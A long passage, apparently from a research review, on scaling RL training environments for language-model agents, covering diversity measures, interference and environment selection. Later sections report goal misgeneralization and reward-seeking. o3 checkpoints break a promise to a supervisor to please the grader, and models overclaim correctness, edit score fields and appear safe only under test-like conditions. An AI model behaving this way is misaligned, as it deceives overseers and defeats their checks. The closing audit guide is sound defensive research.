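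Reasoning environments are simpler. A program generates a random problem, computes the answer and compares it with the agent's. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) assembles a pool of 200 visual environments from earlier work. In one, the agent must find the area of the largest island on a grid map, and settings control the number and size of the islands. RLVE, a collection of 400 reasoning environments, adjusts such settings based on the model's performance.

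The number of environments means something different in each collection.

| Collection | Environments | Contents of one environment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | 1,000 | A database application with about 35 tools and 10 tasks |
| EnvScaler | 191 | A program with about 19 tools and 37 task scenarios |
| GUI-Genesis | 969 for training | One rebuilt app for one task |
| Zhu and colleagues' pool | 200 | A kind of puzzle or game with many instances |

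DiscoGen, a generator of machine-learning research tasks, raises the count much further by combining parts. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, have an agent improve one or more components of a training program, such as its loss function, using some datasets. They then test the improved program on other datasets that the agent has not seen. For a research area with m components, d datasets and b versions of the program, the number of tasks is:

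N = 2 × 3 × b × (2ᵐ − 1) × (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

The factor of 2 covers starting from empty or working components, and the factor of 3 covers optimizing for performance, speed or energy use. At least one component must be changeable, which gives 2ᵐ − 1 choices. Each dataset can be used for development, for testing or not at all, and the last bracket excludes the cases with no development set or no test set.

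With six components, two versions and ten datasets, this comes to about 43 million tasks. An eleventh dataset would roughly triple the count, to 131 million, though the agent would meet only one new dataset. DiscoGen's total of about 100 billion tasks is therefore a poor guide to its variety, as is the count of 25 billion tasks in AdA's larger pool.

### A thousand applications, three fleet managers

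To keep Agent World Model varied, Wang and colleagues rejected any new scenario whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.85 to an existing one, and they capped common categories such as online shopping. As the collection grew, its embedding diversity stayed level and the number of topics kept rising. Tool names overlapped by an average of 0.4% between pairs of environments, and a program that compares the structure of functions found no duplicates in the code.

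These results are weaker evidence of diversity than they appear. If embedding diversity means the average distance between pairs, a level curve does not rule out saturation, because a generator that kept drawing from the same 50 themes would also produce one. Comparing tool names cannot detect a renamed copy, since a command called "list vehicles" in one application and "show fleet" in another would count as different. It is also surprising that no duplicate functions were found in a thousand database applications written to one plan. Most of them presumably need a function that fetches a record by its number, so the comparison program may have missed duplicates.

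The rising number of topics is better evidence, but themes recur. The random sample of scenarios that Wang and colleagues published includes three fleet managers (FleetAxis Commercial Fleet Command, Fleetio and FleetPath Manager) and two workflow tools (FlowMesh Workflow Automation Hub and FlowTrack Team Workflow Hub). Scaling up from three fleet managers in a sample of 100 gives about 30 in the whole collection, but this estimate is rough because the sample is small.

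The applications may also require similar skills even when their themes differ. The pipeline selects scenarios that involve creating, reading, updating and deleting records, and leaves out logging in, browsing and searching for information. Rebooking a lorry's service and rescheduling a patient's appointment can both require only finding a record and changing a date.

The choice of language model made little difference to measured variety. With 100 environments from each of three models, the mean distance between pairs of environments was 0.34 for GPT-5, 0.31 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.35 for Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 scored highest even though all 100 of its environments contained a bug. Wang and colleagues conclude that diversity comes from the design of the pipeline, but the models may instead have similar tendencies, or the measure may be too coarse to distinguish them.

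### Loops that narrow

Repetition is a greater risk when a model trains on its own output. In SPADE, the clearest case, a model that wrote its own training environments kept repeating one maze when it had no outside documents.

Some narrowing would occur even if the model had no favourite themes. Suppose a pool of tasks has a fixed size, and in each round the model replaces the whole pool with rewrites of tasks picked at random. By chance, about 37% of the tasks have no rewrite in the next round, and their lines die out. After 15 rounds, about 11% of the original tasks would still have descendants, or about 41 tasks in a pool of 363. The system for command-line tasks described earlier started with 363 tasks and still had descendants of 218 after 15 rounds. Its pool was not necessarily replaced in this way, but the comparison shows that a loop can keep many more lines alive than random replacement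 would.

Keeping only the tasks that agents solve can also narrow the pool. Depending on their size, agents never solved 24% to 28% of Agent World Model's training tasks during training. Discarding all of these would lose any that a better agent could have learned from, but keeping them all would also keep the broken ones.

Neither Agent World Model nor GUI-Genesis has such a loop yet, but both papers suggest adding one. Cao and colleagues found that a model could sometimes build a working app but not complete the task in it, which shows that a model can set itself tasks beyond its present ability. They see this as a route to self-improvement, but they did not test whether those tasks would stay varied over many rounds.

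The most common remedy is to supply material the model did not write, such as the documents that made SPADE's environments far more varied. *ASTRA* (2026) bases its example interactions on the documentation of 1,585 tool servers, which offer 19,036 tools in 41 domains. When it has only a tool's documentation, a model imitates the tool's responses and makes 20% of the calls fail. For reinforcement learning, *ASTRA* breaks a question into smaller ones that require tools, then turns these into a program with checkable answers.

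EnvScaler uses existing tasks and GUI-Genesis uses recorded screens, and this outside material seems to prevent repetition. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues describe a shift away from such material. Environments were first based on existing tasks, then on real software, and later written from scratch by models. Writing from scratch is the most flexible method, but it removes the outside material.

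### Four rising curves

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 10, 100 and 526 environments from Agent World Model. They lacked the computing budget for all 1,000. They tested it on three outside benchmarks, which covered calls to software functions, customer-service conversations and tasks on real tool servers. Training on 10 environments made the agent much worse, training on 100 brought a large improvement, and training on 526 improved it further.

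The number of tasks rose along with the number of environments, so either could explain the curve. A full training run has 96 steps with 64 tasks each, or 6,144 tasks counting repeats. Ten environments contain at most 100 distinct tasks, so each would come up more than 60 times on average. The 526 environments supplied 3,315 tasks, which would come up about twice each. The agent trained on ten environments may have overfitted to its short list of tasks. If so, writing more tasks for those environments might have helped as much as adding new environments.

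Training on hundreds of applications helped the larger, 8-billion-parameter agent much less on tasks that require long sequences of calls. On the function-calling benchmark, its score rose from 53.6 to 80.3 on simple tasks but only from 43.9 to 45.0 on these harder ones.

Song and colleagues found a similar curve using a different training method, in which a small model imitates a larger model's recorded attempts. Scores on two outside benchmarks rose steeply between 0 and 20 environments and more slowly after that. Adding environments again also added training data.

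Song and colleagues also used embeddings of the topics and tools to split their environments into the half most similar to the test software and the half least similar. Training on either half gave about the same score on the function-calling test, well above the original model's. They infer that the agents learned ways of solving problems that carry over between applications. The result fits that view, but it would also arise if the embeddings did not measure the similarities that matter.

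GUI-Genesis provides narrower evidence. Performance rose steadily as the number of training apps grew from 240 to 480 and 969, but the 149 test apps came from the same pipeline as the training apps. Each app contains one task, so the effect of more apps can't be separated from the effect of more tasks. Only the agent trained on the full set was also tested on the real WeChat apps. It completed 63 of 149 tasks there, compared with 55 for the untrained agent and 61 for an agent trained on real apps. The generated apps were far cheaper to run than the real ones.

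In DiscoGen's experiment, Goldie and colleagues changed only the research agent's prompt. Prompts developed on more tasks worked better, including in areas of machine learning excluded from development. Testing on excluded areas is more demanding than testing on new combinations of familiar parts, though the result applies to prompt tuning, not model training.

### When more environments did not help

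Zhu and colleagues varied how much of their pool of environments they trained agents on, but kept the amount of training fixed at 7,680 problems per run. The agents see an image of each puzzle or game and either answer once or act over several turns. As the number of environments grew, the agents' success rate rose and fell without steadily improving.

One possible cause is interference, where learning one environment undoes some of what the agent has learned in another. To test for this, they trained agents on six puzzles separately, then one agent on all six. They did this once with the puzzles shown as images and once with the same puzzles written as text.

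| Form of the puzzles | Separate agents | One agent for all six | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.4% | 69.5% | −1.3% |
| Images | 48.4% | 43.2% | −10.7% |

The logic of the puzzles was identical, so it cannot by itself explain the larger loss with images. Nearly half of that loss came from one puzzle, a small sudoku, where success fell from 72.9% to 59.1%. The shared agent also had less practice on each puzzle, which may matter more when it has to learn to read the image as well.

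*Gradients* provide a more direct measure of interference. An environment's gradient is a list of numbers giving the direction in which training there would adjust the network. As with embeddings, the cosine of the angle between two gradients measures how closely they agree. A value near 1 means that both environments would adjust the network in nearly the same direction, while a negative value means that a step that helps in one tends to hurt in the other. The image versions had more strongly negative pairs than the text versions.

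### Choosing 30 environments by ability

Zhu and colleagues used these gradients in *ability-aware environment selection*, a rule for choosing a smaller training set. The rule first profiles each environment based on what agents do there.

1. Collect 40 attempts, half from a small model and half from a stronger one, so that they include both good strategies and typical failures.
2. Have a language model divide each attempt into named abilities, such as identifying the target's position, and merge different names for the same ability.
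3. Drop rare abilities, and separate the core ones from incidental ones such as formatting the answer.
4. Record how often each ability occurs and which abilities follow one another.

The 200 environments had 72 core abilities between them. The rule then adds one environment at a time, always taking the one with the highest score:

score = new coverage − redundancy − conflict

*New coverage* is the total weight of the abilities that no chosen environment covers yet, with core abilities counting for more. *Redundancy* is the similarity between the candidate's profile and the closest profile already chosen. *Conflict* is the size of the most negative cosine between the candidate's gradient and that of any chosen environment, or zero if none is negative. Selection stops when the set covers all core abilities.

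Suppose a maze would add two core abilities worth 1 each, but has a redundancy of 0.9 and a conflict of 0.6, so its score is 2 − 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.5. A card game that adds only one such ability, with a redundancy of 0.2 and no conflict, scores 0.8, so the rule selects the card game. The two penalties usually matter most late in the process, when few abilities remain uncovered.

The rule chose 30 environments, including sudoku, poker and a sliding-car puzzle. Zhu and colleagues compared them with 30 chosen at random, spread evenly over human-defined categories, and with all 170 environments left after setting 30 aside for testing. The average relative gains over the untrained models were 95.6% for the 30 chosen by ability, 44.6% for the random 30 and 43.4% for the full set.

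These averages combine two model sizes and two kinds of test, one with new instances of familiar environments and one with the 30 unseen environments. The first kind does not compare the full set fairly. Both it and the ability-based set were tested on the 30 environments chosen by ability, on which the second agent had spent all its training. The unseen environments give a better comparison:

| Training set | 4B model, one turn | 4B model, several turns | 8B model, one turn | 8B model, several turns |
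|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| Random 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 chosen by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

(4B and 8B are the models' sizes in billions of parameters. One-turn scores are success rates in per cent, and the others are returns on a common scale.)

The ability-based set did best in every column. It also beat the random set when Zhu and colleagues used the same selection to train a model from a different family. However, the list of 72 abilities came from all 200 environments, including the 30 test ones, so the selection rule may have indirectly used some information about the test.

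### Coverage without conflict control

Removing parts of the rule shows which of them mattered. These are the relative gains of the smaller model on unseen environments:

| How the environments were chosen | Number | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 30 | 40.3% |
| Without the redundancy penalty | 41 | 25.3% |
| Distance between embeddings of the code | 30 | 19.5% |
| Without the conflict penalty | 34 | 2.8% |
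| Distance between embeddings of the descriptions | 30 | 2.8% |
| Random | 30 | 2.2% |

Every version of the rule runs until it has covered all the core abilities, so removing conflict control left coverage and low redundancy in place. That version did hardly better than random choice and worse than selection by code embeddings, which also ignored conflict. The experiment does not show that ability profiles are a better measure of diversity than code. Testing that would require adding the conflict penalty to the selection by code embeddings.

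The 2.8% is an average of two opposite results. Without the conflict penalty, the score still rose 34% on one-turn environments, from 13.8 to 18.5, but fell 28% on multi-turn environments, from 9.5 to 6.8. Conflict control mainly protected performance over several turns. That part of the test has only ten environments with low scores, and the published figures don't include the spread between repeated runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

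Estimating the gradients also takes a lot of computation. Each environment required 1,600 attempts, or at least 272,000 for the 170 candidates. A training run of 7,680 problems with 16 attempts at each uses about 123,000. The comparison at equal compute leaves out the attempts used for estimation, though a developer who trains several models on the same set would need to run them only once.

### Less practice on each environment

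If training uses 7,680 problems in total, an agent trained on 30 environments gets 256 problems from each, while an agent trained on 170 gets about 45. Training on the full set may have done badly because the agent had too little practice in each environment.

Zhu and colleagues tested this by giving every environment 256 problems, so that the full set received 5.7 times as much training as the chosen 30. The smaller model's one-turn score on unseen environments rose from 17.6 to 20.5, close to the 21.0 it reached with the chosen set. Its multi-turn score rose from 8.3 to 9.8, well below the chosen set's 12.2. Too little practice therefore explains most of the one-turn gap but less than half of the multi-turn gap. The additional training also took more computation than selecting the 30, so counting the computation spent on gradients does not overturn the result.

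They then repeated the growth experiment with 256 problems per environment. Success on 20 familiar environments peaked at 66.3% with 40 training environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. Success on unseen environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. The agent practiced the 20 familiar environments just as much in the larger runs, so lack of practice cannot explain its decline on them, which makes this result the best evidence in the paper for interference.

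However, the figures for unseen environments are hard to reconcile with the earlier table. Training on 60 environments that the rule had not selected gave a peak of 36.4%, far above the scores from the 30 chosen by ability. The two results may have been scored differently. If they are comparable, a larger set with enough practice on each environment did better than the smaller set chosen by ability.

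The order of difficulty also mattered. Zhu and colleagues added a curriculum that starts with small puzzles and written descriptions of the image, then enlarges the puzzles and gradually removes the descriptions. It raised the average gain from 44.6% to 73.7% for the random set and from 95.6% to 143.2% for the chosen set. On the chosen set, it also beat RLVE's method of adjusting difficulty, scoring 22.1 to 21.2 on unseen one-turn environments and 16.8 to 13.7 on the others. Better-matched difficulty can therefore considerably improve the results of training on a badly chosen set, without any new environments.

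### Logarithm or plateau

If performance grows with the logarithm of the number of environments, each doubling adds the same amount. Going from 500 to 1,000 environments then helps as much as going from 10 to 20, but requires 50 times as many new environments. If the collection lacks diversity, performance should instead level off once new environments only repeat what the agent has already practised.

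The published curves don't show whether growth is logarithmic or approaches a plateau. EnvScaler's curve rises steeply and then more slowly, which fits either pattern. Agent World Model and GUI-Genesis have only three points each. Cao and colleagues describe their curve as linear and expect further gains from generating more apps, but three points are too few to establish this.

Agent World Model's 474 unused environments could be used to test directly whether gains follow a logarithmic curve or plateau. If the curve is logarithmic, going from 526 to 1,000 environments should add about 39% as much as going from 100 to 526 did, whereas a plateau should mean almost no gain. The test would have to hold the number of tasks and the amount of practice on each constant so that it doesn't again mix the effects of variety and quantity.

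The curve that Zhu and colleagues found falls as environments are added, so it fits neither description. Their environments range from poker to counting trees in a graph, and the agent has to interpret a different kind of picture in each. Agent World Model's applications all use text and the same command format, which may be why adding more of them caused no visible interference. If so, the similarity that makes a collection less varied also makes it easier to train on. The fall may also depend on the order in which environments were added, since each larger set contained all the smaller ones. Repeating the experiment in several random orders would show whether the decline comes from the number of environments or from a few that conflict with the rest.

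## What varied training does to an agent's goals

Training on many environments can make an agent skilful without making it pursue the goal its developer intended. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them as if it had a different goal. A goal here is just a reward function that fits the agent's behaviour.

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, the platform game in which Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of training levels. The coin was always at the far right end, so running to the right earned the same reward as going for the coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues took agents trained this way and tested them on levels with the coin elsewhere. The agents still ran right instead of collecting it.

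If the coin is always at the right-hand wall, no other variety in CoinRun levels can separate the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the wall. A generator could add a million levels with new pits, enemies and backgrounds, and an agent would earn the same reward in each by pursuing either goal. Testing on new seeds would not reveal the problem either, because an agent that solves 98% of unseen levels may be seeking the coin or the wall.

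### Levels that tell two goals apart

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) classify levels by whether they distinguish the intended goal from a *proxy goal*, which earns similar rewards in most of training.

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal.
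- A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has a regret above a chosen margin C under the intended goal.

The main example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the corner. If the cheese is in the corner, the level is non-distinguishing. Moving the cheese usually makes the level distinguishing, but not if the cheese lies on the only route to the corner, because the mouse then reaches the cheese whichever goal it pursues.

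Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training rarely finds the exact optimum. If training stops anywhere within ε of the best average return, and α is at most ε, it may stop at this policy. With one distinguishing level in 1,000, the policy loses at most 0.001 on average in training. If every level after training is distinguishing with a margin of 0.5, the same policy can lose more than 0.5.

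Training on worst-case regret closes this gap in theory, because one distinguishing level is enough to give the proxy policy high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return on every mix of levels. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on each level. The guarantee is looser when the agent sees only part of the level.

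The proof assumes that the teacher can supply distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. The result for average return shows only that misgeneralization is possible. The goal an agent learns also depends on what its network learns most easily.

### How rare the distinguishing levels can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested every agent on distinguishing levels. The last column gives the approximate share at which domain randomization stopped producing misgeneralization.

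| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The regret-based methods, robust prioritized level replay (PLR) and ACCEL, usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which a graph algorithm computed by solving each level. It worked in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. At the lowest of these shares, a sample of 10,000 levels has about a 10% chance of containing a distinguishing level.

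The other combinations failed once distinguishing levels became too rare. PLR can replay only levels the generator has already produced, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralization even if the generator produced no distinguishing levels.

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it estimated regret as the agent's highest return so far on a level minus its current average return. Non-distinguishing levels had three keys and ten chests, while distinguishing ones had ten keys and three chests. With so few chests in the distinguishing levels, the agent seldom got a high return by chance, so the estimate was too low and ACCEL did not prioritise the levels that would have corrected the agent. The theory therefore holds up best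 where a program can compute regret exactly, which is rarely possible outside small worlds like these.

### What diversity scores miss

A general diversity score gives distinguishing levels no special weight. In the 13 by 13 maze, moving the goal changes two cells, while two random layouts differ in about 70. A developer who selected levels by the number of differing cells would choose new layouts every time and might never move the goal. Yet Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that Langosco and colleagues prevented misgeneralization in CoinRun by making only 2% of the training levels distinguishing.

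Measures based on the agent's performance can miss these levels too. An agent that always runs to the corner has a success rate p of zero when the cheese is elsewhere. The level's learnability score, p(1−p), is then also zero, as it is for an impossible maze, so sampling for learnability would drop the level. PATA-EC compares environments by how they rank a group of agents. If every agent ignores the cheese, they all fail and tie, as they would if the cheese were walled in, so PATA-EC can't distinguish the two levels.

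Both problems are inferred from the formulas, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues knew of no study of learnability-based selection in this context. Timing probably matters, because an agent that still wanders early in training will sometimes find the cheese by accident, which gives the level a positive score. A developer should therefore include distinguishing levels from the start and report their share separately from any diversity score.

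### A goal that earns reward everywhere

Distinguishing levels cannot remove the proxy of doing whatever the *grader* (the automatic process that scores the agent) rewards. An agent that pursues this proxy earns full reward on every training level, including those that separate the cheese from the corner. Minimax regret does not help, because developers compute regret from the same rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. They warn that, for this reason, expanding the training distribution may not remove it.

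More variety may even encourage reward seeking. Adding environments without adding computation gives an agent less practice at each skill that works in only one environment. Reward seeking works in all of them, so the agent keeps practicing it.

The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to derive the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. The model sorts attempts into those that involve reasoning about the grader and those that rely on a *local skill*, meaning direct knowledge of the task. The essay compares its equations to replicator dynamics, the standard model of how traits spread in a population:

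dq/dt = q(1 − q)(a − b)

Here q is the share of reward-seeking attempts, a is their average reward and b is the average reward of the other attempts. Reward-seeking spreads while a is greater than b. Practice also improves the local skill, which closes the gap between a and b, so the outcome depends on whether reward-seeking spreads faster than the gap closes.

A simplified calculation shows how the number of environments can change the result. Suppose 1% of attempts are reward-seeking at first and earn 0.2 more than the others, and this advantage decays at a rate of 0.1. By the equation, the logarithm of the odds of reward-seeking rises by 0.2/0.1 = 2, so its share ends at about 7%. If the agent instead trains on 21 environments, with as much practice in each as before, and training in each one strengthens reward-seeking in every other by a tenth as much as in its own, the total rise triples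 to 6 and the share ends at about 80%. If the local skills carried over equally well, the advantage would decay three times as fast and the share would again end at about 7%.

The essay's own, more detailed model assumes that both kinds of attempt can eventually reach perfect performance, that each skill improves in proportion to its use, that effects from different environments add up, and that getting better at one kind of attempt does not help with the other. In simulations with environments that differed from one another, more diversity led to more reward-seeking as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the direct skills. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to become dominant.

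The essay calls some of these assumptions unrealistic and says the model needs empirical tests. One reader objected that it leaves out how much training it takes to learn a skill. If reasoning about the grader helps only an agent that already has the local skill, improving that skill further may help more. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test arguments like the essay's.

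### What researchers have observed

Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. They taught these beliefs through training because a model that reads such a claim in its prompt may realize it is being tested.

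Researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The models were checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations involving style preferences, such as the choice of quotation marks, the tendency to side with the grader also trended upward, though more in some than in others. When neither party was the grader, preferences changed comparatively little. OpenAI also found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as some training runs progressed, both in games and in tests of capability and alignment.

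These findings fit the prediction about diversity but do not test it, because they concern the amount of reinforcement learning rather than its variety. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. A direct test would train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments with equal computation, then apply the same measurement to each copy.

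### Flaws that many environments share

Automatic checkers make the problem worse when they reward the wrong thing. In the burger-ordering app from the previous section, an agent could earn half the reward by ordering nothing. If only one app had that flaw, the agent would learn a quirk of that app, but if one pipeline wrote checkers with the same flaw for a thousand apps, the agent would be rewarded for doing nothing in every one of them. Training would then reinforce doing nothing like any other general skill. The apps' embeddings could still be far apart, so a diversity score would not reveal the flaw.

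*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studied four environments with deliberate weaknesses. Models learned to overclaim that their answers were correct, copy text that raised an automatic score, change a score field they could access, and appear safe only in situations that resembled tests. Their normal performance sometimes stayed the same or improved as these shortcuts spread, so a rising task score is not evidence that the checkers work. According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, which appears to describe the same experiments, nobody told the models to cheat.

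How far such habits carry over is less clear. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* trained two models on a large set of coding environments that they could cheat, chosen to vary the possible cheats as much as possible. The resulting tendency to cheat generalized only in part. The models learned to cheat reliably and also cheated in a chess evaluation, but they sometimes passed up shortcuts that were obvious to the researchers. Højmark and colleagues found a stronger effect on sensitivity to the grader. The average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b model and 86 for a version trained to cheat on tests.

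### Auditing a collection

A developer can check a collection for undistinguished goals before training on it.

1. List goals that could earn the same reward as the intended one. Candidates include a place where the target usually lies, an object that usually accompanies it and an intermediate step such as collecting keys.
2. For each candidate, write or train a policy that pursues only that goal. In a maze, this can be a path planner that heads for the corner.
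3. Run the policy on a random sample of levels, and count those where it falls short of the best return by more than the chosen margin.
4. If the count is low, add levels that separate the two goals, and keep some of them for testing.

If none of 1,000 random levels separates the goals, the developer can be 95% confident that the true share of levels that do is below about 0.3%. Agents trained with domain randomization misgeneralized at about that share in all three mouse environments.

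To check a collection of environments for shared flaws, a developer can run agents that deserve no reward, such as one that does nothing, one that claims success without doing the task, and one that tries to edit the score. Any reward they earn points to a faulty checker. The developer can then train an agent briefly, read its highest-scoring attempts, turn each exploit into a script, and run the scripts across the collection. An exploit that works in 3% of environments has a 95% chance of showing up at least once in a random sample of 100.

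The developer should start with the exploits that work in the most environments and trace each to the template or prompt that produced the flawed checkers, since repairing it may fix hundreds of them at once. During training, people or independently written code should also grade a sample of attempts. If the checkers' scores rise while these grades do not, the agent has probably found a flaw that the scripts missed.
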